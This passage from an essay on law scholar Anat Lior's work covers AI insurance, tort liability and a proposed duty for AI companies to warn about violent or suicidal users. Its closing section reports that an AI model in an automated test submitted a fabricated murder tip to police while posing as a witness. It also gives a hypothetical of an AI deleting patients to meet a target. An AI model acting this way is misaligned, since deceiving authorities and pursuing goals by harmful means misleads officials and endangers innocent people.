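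Lior had predicted this in *Innovating Liability*, where she expected insurers to exclude AI from ordinary policies and then sell AI cover as an extra, as they had done with cyber risk. By 2026 she was less sure. She told Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that she didn't expect a similar run of exclusions, because AI is a general-purpose technology. So far her earlier prediction looks better, though the availability of an exclusion doesn't mean that most insurers use it. She also told Douglas that insurers usually fix silent cover only after a big loss, and that she expected such a loss soon.

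The largest AI developers seem to want more insurance than anyone will sell them. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much as it might need for the lawsuits it could face. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. In 2023 Lior had expected big technology companies to skip insurance because they could afford to pay for accidents themselves.

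Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unfounded. They point out that cyber insurance also started small and is now worth $16.6 billion a year in the United States. But growth in sales wouldn't show whether insurers make AI safer, since cyber insurance grew while doing little to improve security.

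### Can insurers regulate the worst risks?

The think tank CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it, when they could be setting standards for companies to meet. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the main obstacle is that insurers can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry body, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and did poorly on five more.

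Lior argues that companies will share information with insurers because they want coverage, and because an insurer can refuse to pay a customer who lied. This gives an insurer some power over a small firm that needs a policy, but much less over a developer that can pay claims itself or doesn't fully understand its own system.

Insurers may also lack a motive to reduce risk. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat have argued that insurers benefit in the long run from a riskier world, because people with nothing to fear don't buy insurance. Lior replies that public pressure and regulation push insurers to support safer technology anyway. That may be true, but it means that insurers' support for safety depends on pressure from outside the industry.

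Catastrophes are even harder for insurance to handle. If the 50 companies in the earlier example all relied on the same AI model, one fault could produce 50 claims in a week, and the insurer would owe $500 million after collecting $12.5 million in premiums. Policy limits cap the insurer's losses, but they also weaken its incentive to prevent catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy stops at $10 million pays the same for a $10 million accident as for a $10 billion one.

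In 2023 Lior thought that AI accidents would mostly resemble car and workplace accidents, which insurers handle well. She acknowledged that AI systems run on common technologies and may fail together, but thought companies could limit this risk by running their products on separate systems. By December 2025 she and Madhok were describing how the failure of one widely used AI platform could cause losses across the economy, and they reported that some experts favoured government-backed reinsurance for such events.

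Lior wrote that insurers might be unable to cover AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, because nobody knows what the risks are. She expected such AI to be decades away, if it came at all. She still predicted that insurers would try to cover it, because demand would be so strong. If the market failed, she would turn to compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. But strong demand doesn't help insurers work out a price, and a fund can't compensate anyone after a disaster that leaves no survivors.

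Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, starts from that problem. He proposes that the government insure AI developers and charge them compulsory fees based on how risky they are. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Developers would pay for dangerous work before any disaster, when the fee could still change what they do. In proposing a government backstop, Lior doesn't say what companies would pay for it. If they paid nothing, the backstop would create its own moral hazard.

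*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which Lior had also suggested in 2023. Investors earn interest on these bonds, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose their money and it goes towards the losses. Reti and Weil think the bonds could also push AI labs towards tougher safety standards. The bonds would bring in more money but wouldn't solve the shortage of data, because investors would still have to judge the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

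In her 2023 slides, Lior calls insurance a complement to tort law, legislation and other regulation, and she has never claimed that it could manage AI alone. This view is easiest to defend for everyday accidents, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. For catastrophes, her proposals rely mostly on governments.

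## What has she taught, written and argued since joining Drexel?

Since 2023 Lior has argued that courts can deal with most AI accidents using existing tort law. In 2026 she addressed violence and self-harm by people who use chatbots, and proposed that AI companies should sometimes have a legal duty to step in.

### Her post, courses and other roles

By late November 2026, Drexel University listed Lior as an associate professor in its list of law faculty, but its page for journalists still had her as an assistant professor, the rank she started with. Neither gives a date for the promotion. News outlets were calling her an assistant professor as late as August 2026, so the promotion may have been recent, although outlets often copy old biographies.

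Lior's CV lists two courses from her first year, Torts in autumn 2023 and AI and the Law in spring 2024. That spring she also became a reader for a doctoral thesis at Reichman on lethal autonomous drones.

Drexel describes her as a winter research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, while the institute's page *Prof Anat Lior* calls her a research affiliate. She sits on Montgomery County's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence for the Public Good and remains affiliated with the ISP and the Schmidt Program at Yale. Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, lists her as a scientist in the risk stream at its Wisconsin site.

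Lior has also written recently on subjects other than accidents. In 2023 she published an article on how partnerships between companies and universities affect open science in AI, and another with Zemer on how the Nazis took over Jewish authors' works. By mid-2024 she had an article on quantum computing and privacy awaiting publication.

### Does AI need new tort law?

In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior largely rejects the idea that AI will overwhelm tort law. She points out that people expected the same of the hot air balloon, the car and the internet, and that tort law adapted each time. The University of Chicago Law Review's online edition published the article in November 2024, after she took part in a symposium on AI at the law school that April.

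She is suspicious of companies that present AI as something separate from themselves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and made the airline honour the discount.

Proximate cause is a harder problem, because it usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Lior thinks this is fairly simple when someone deliberately misuses an AI system or when the system malfunctions, but much less so when the system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend (an alignment failure).

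Lior wants courts to ask whether anyone could have foreseen that an AI system would meet its target in some harmful way, rather than whether anyone could have foreseen the particular way it did so. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system deletes the patients who have waited longest. One of them misses an operation and gets worse. If the court asks whether anyone could have foreseen the deletions, the answer is probably no, and the patient loses. The answer to Lior's broader question is yes. She prefers it because AI companies know about the alignment problem and sell their systems anyway. If courts ask the narrower question, she warns, companies could use the problem to avoid liability altogether.

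American law already lets judges and juries choose how generally to frame the question of foreseeability. But a very general question is too easy to answer. Lior cites the thought experiment of an AI that destroys the world in order to make paperclips, and says it shows that catastrophic harm is foreseeable. If that is enough, almost any harm from AI is foreseeable, and proximate cause hardly limits liability. She doesn't say how general courts should let the question be.

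She also wants courts to consider market share liability, which a California court established in the 1980 *Sindell* case. Pregnant women had taken the drug DES, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. The daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company could owe damages in proportion to its share, so one with 40% of the market would owe $400,000 of a $1 million loss.

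Courts have rarely used this rule for anything except DES. Lior thinks it suits AI because a few companies dominate the industry, their systems work in similar ways, and some harms (from AI-assisted gene editing, for example) may take years to appear. The rule would also encourage companies to keep track of the products they release. The comparison is imperfect, since DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it, whereas two language models can produce quite different answers to the same question. People also usually know which chatbot they used.

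### Strict liability for now

In the Chicago article, Lior qualifies her case for strict liability and suggests that such liability may be temporary. She describes a cycle in which courts are strict with a new technology while they know little about it, then relax to negligence or to "safe harbours" that protect companies from liability in certain conditions. She thinks AI should follow the same cycle and move to negligence "if and when it becomes safe enough".

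Lior thinks negligence doesn't work well yet for AI because nobody agrees on what reasonable care means there. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $50,000 test would remove a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. P × L is $100,000, so a company that skips the test is negligent. If the chance is really 0.1%, P × L is only $10,000 and skipping the test is reasonable. A jury that doesn't know which probability is right can't apply the formula.

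This is a good reason to delay applying negligence, but it doesn't fit well with her earlier argument that someone else must pay because software has no money, which is still true of a robot that has been on the market for thirty years.

The history is also more mixed than her cycle suggests. Many American states began with strict liability for damage aircraft caused on the ground and later relaxed it. But the law on defective products became stricter in the 1960s, and workers' compensation, which Lior mentions herself, replaced negligence with payments that don't depend on fault.

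Courts had not resolved the question by December 2025, when Lior told the Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* that most AI disputes settle before a judge decides them. Courts may never adopt strict liability for AI. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system.

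Lior's comments in the same article suggest one way to do that. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," she said. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. This works well when everyone knows what a careful driver would have done, but it is less useful when an AI system misreads a scan that a careful doctor might also have misread.

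She also told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. She had predicted that responsibility would tend to move from makers to operators as AI spread, but her comments suggest she doesn't think this has happened yet.

### A duty to warn or protect

People don't normally have a legal duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. Therapists are an exception in most American states because of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her soon afterwards.

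Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists can have a duty to protect people from their patients. When a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow them to, and four that recognise no such duty. She considers whether AI companies should have a similar duty.

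Her main example is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and herself on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations for their fascination with extreme violence and had suspended her account in June 2025. The company considered alerting the authorities but decided not to, because its policy required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The province's premier, David Eby, suggested that OpenAI might have had a chance to prevent the shooting. Outsiders could not easily judge this when Lior wrote, because nobody had published the conversations and the shooting came about eight months after the suspension.

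Her second example involves self-harm. Jonathan Gavalas, a young man from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, and his father sued Google the following March. The father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged Gavalas to kill himself after he formed a romantic attachment to it. He also alleges that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it. The suit claims that Gemini was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings, and that Google was negligent in both the design and the warnings. Lior thinks the flags could also support a claim that Google failed in a duty to protect Gavalas.

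She would start with a narrow duty that applies only when a company's automated system flags a user and people then review the case. The company might have to restrict the account or, in extreme circumstances, alert the authorities or an emergency contact. Courts would work out the details. Lior (2026) made the same proposal to general readers that May in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, which *Fortune* republished as *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*.

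OpenAI's decision about Van Rootselaar fits this rule well because people at the company had reviewed her case. The Gavalas case fits less well because Lior describes 38 flags but doesn't mention any human review. Under the narrowest version of her rule, Google might have owed him nothing.

A company that breached the duty would be liable for negligence, which in 2024 Lior had called unsuitable for AI harms. The two positions can be reconciled because a court would mostly judge how people at the company responded to a warning, which it could do without knowing how the chatbot works. It also wouldn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a "product" with a defect, as it would under products liability.

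### Objections to the duty

Even trained therapists find violence hard to predict, and the people who review flagged conversations usually aren't therapists. The number of users makes the problem much worse. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning serious violence. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. If reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless people and missed nobody dangerous, they would still report about 11 harmless people for every dangerous one.

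Lior accepts that the duty would cause many false alarms, and that people could lose their accounts or have their conversations passed to the authorities by mistake. She would require human review and begin with the most serious and credible threats, though she admits that human oversight has proved fragile in other technologies. A high threshold would reduce false alarms, but OpenAI didn't report Van Rootselaar because its threshold was already high. The duty would change the outcome in such cases only if courts set a lower threshold than the company did, which would mean more false alarms.

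Another objection is that the company may not know who is in danger. Poddar named Tarasoff, but many people write about violence without naming anyone. Courts that followed *Tarasoff* have disagreed about whether it is enough that the harm was foreseeable or whether a closer connection to the victim is required. Lior leaves the standard to future courts. Her proposal partly avoids this problem because a company can alert the police without knowing who the target is. With self-harm, the person at risk is obvious, but it may be unclear whom to tell, so she suggests that even adult users might name an emergency contact.

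Lior also worries that a broad version of the duty would push companies to spy on users and let governments collect what the companies find, possibly in breach of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. An AI company may hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, compared with the dozens of patients a therapist sees. Under a narrow duty, she expects companies to keep conversations inaccessible unless an automated system flags them. This would limit what employees see, but the software would still have to scan everyone's conversations to decide which to flag.

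She even treats weak privacy law as a point in the proposal's favour. Therapists must break a strict duty of confidentiality to warn anyone, whereas AI companies owe their users much less. This makes a duty to warn easier to fit into existing law, but it doesn't show that users should have so little privacy. A strong federal privacy law would weaken this part of her argument.

Finally, companies might stop monitoring so that they never learn anything that triggers the duty. Lior replies that courts would probably reject this "willful blindness", given the clear evidence that serious harm is already happening. The *Tarasoff* ruling offers some support, because it covers dangers a therapist should have recognised as well as those the therapist did recognise. But Lior's proposed duty begins only after a flag and a human review. Companies could therefore avoid it by reviewing fewer cases, unless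 courts also held them liable for failing to look, which would make the duty considerably broader than the one she proposes.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh raises a broader worry about surveillance in *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. The post came before Lior's article and responds to a different one, "Should AI Psychotherapy App Marketers Have a Tarasoff Duty?". Volokh is sceptical of the *Tarasoff* ruling, though he admits that most judges who have considered it disagree with him, and he thinks a court could plausibly extend it to AI therapy apps. He worries that similar duties could then spread to other products, so that a car might have to report a driver who seems drunk and a smart speaker might have to report suspicious questions. He suggests that legislatures or courts may need to stop tort law from pushing manufacturers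 to report on their users.

Lior's proposal is narrower than the one Volokh fears, since it wouldn't require a company to start monitoring. It would still attach legal consequences to existing monitoring, and many devices collect data about their users.

Volokh also notes that people already have a duty to take reasonable care when they do something that might help another person cause harm. That duty could matter in a case Lior mentions in her May column. A man accused of killing two students at Florida State University in April 2025 allegedly asked ChatGPT how to use his gun most effectively. If ChatGPT helped him, the victims' families might be able to argue that OpenAI was negligent without relying on *Tarasoff*.

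### A false tip to the police

Journalists now often ask Lior about cases like these. In September 2026 Al Jazeera interviewed her about whether AI companies could be liable for mass shootings. In November TheStreet interviewed her about the risks that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in its prospectus.

In October she wrote about an AI model that had itself sent the police false information. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic was running an automated test in which a model interacted with randomly chosen websites. One was a Philadelphia police site for information about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a made-up tip on 18 July, posing as someone who might know about a case. A filter marked the tip as spam before it reached detectives, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia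 Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) also reports.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic said that this and similar incidents had "minimal real-world impact", and it turned off Claude's internet access during internal tests until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

In a column published in The Conversation on 21 October, Lior used the incident to discuss the risks of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the column's title, an agent can follow its instructions and still cause trouble.

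Under Lior's theory that AI resembles an employee, it would be easy to identify who was responsible, because Anthropic both built the model and ran the test. But the spam filter prevented most of the harm the tip could have done, so there was little to compensate. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, that person might have had a claim, and Lior's rule would have made Anthropic pay even if it had designed the test carefully.
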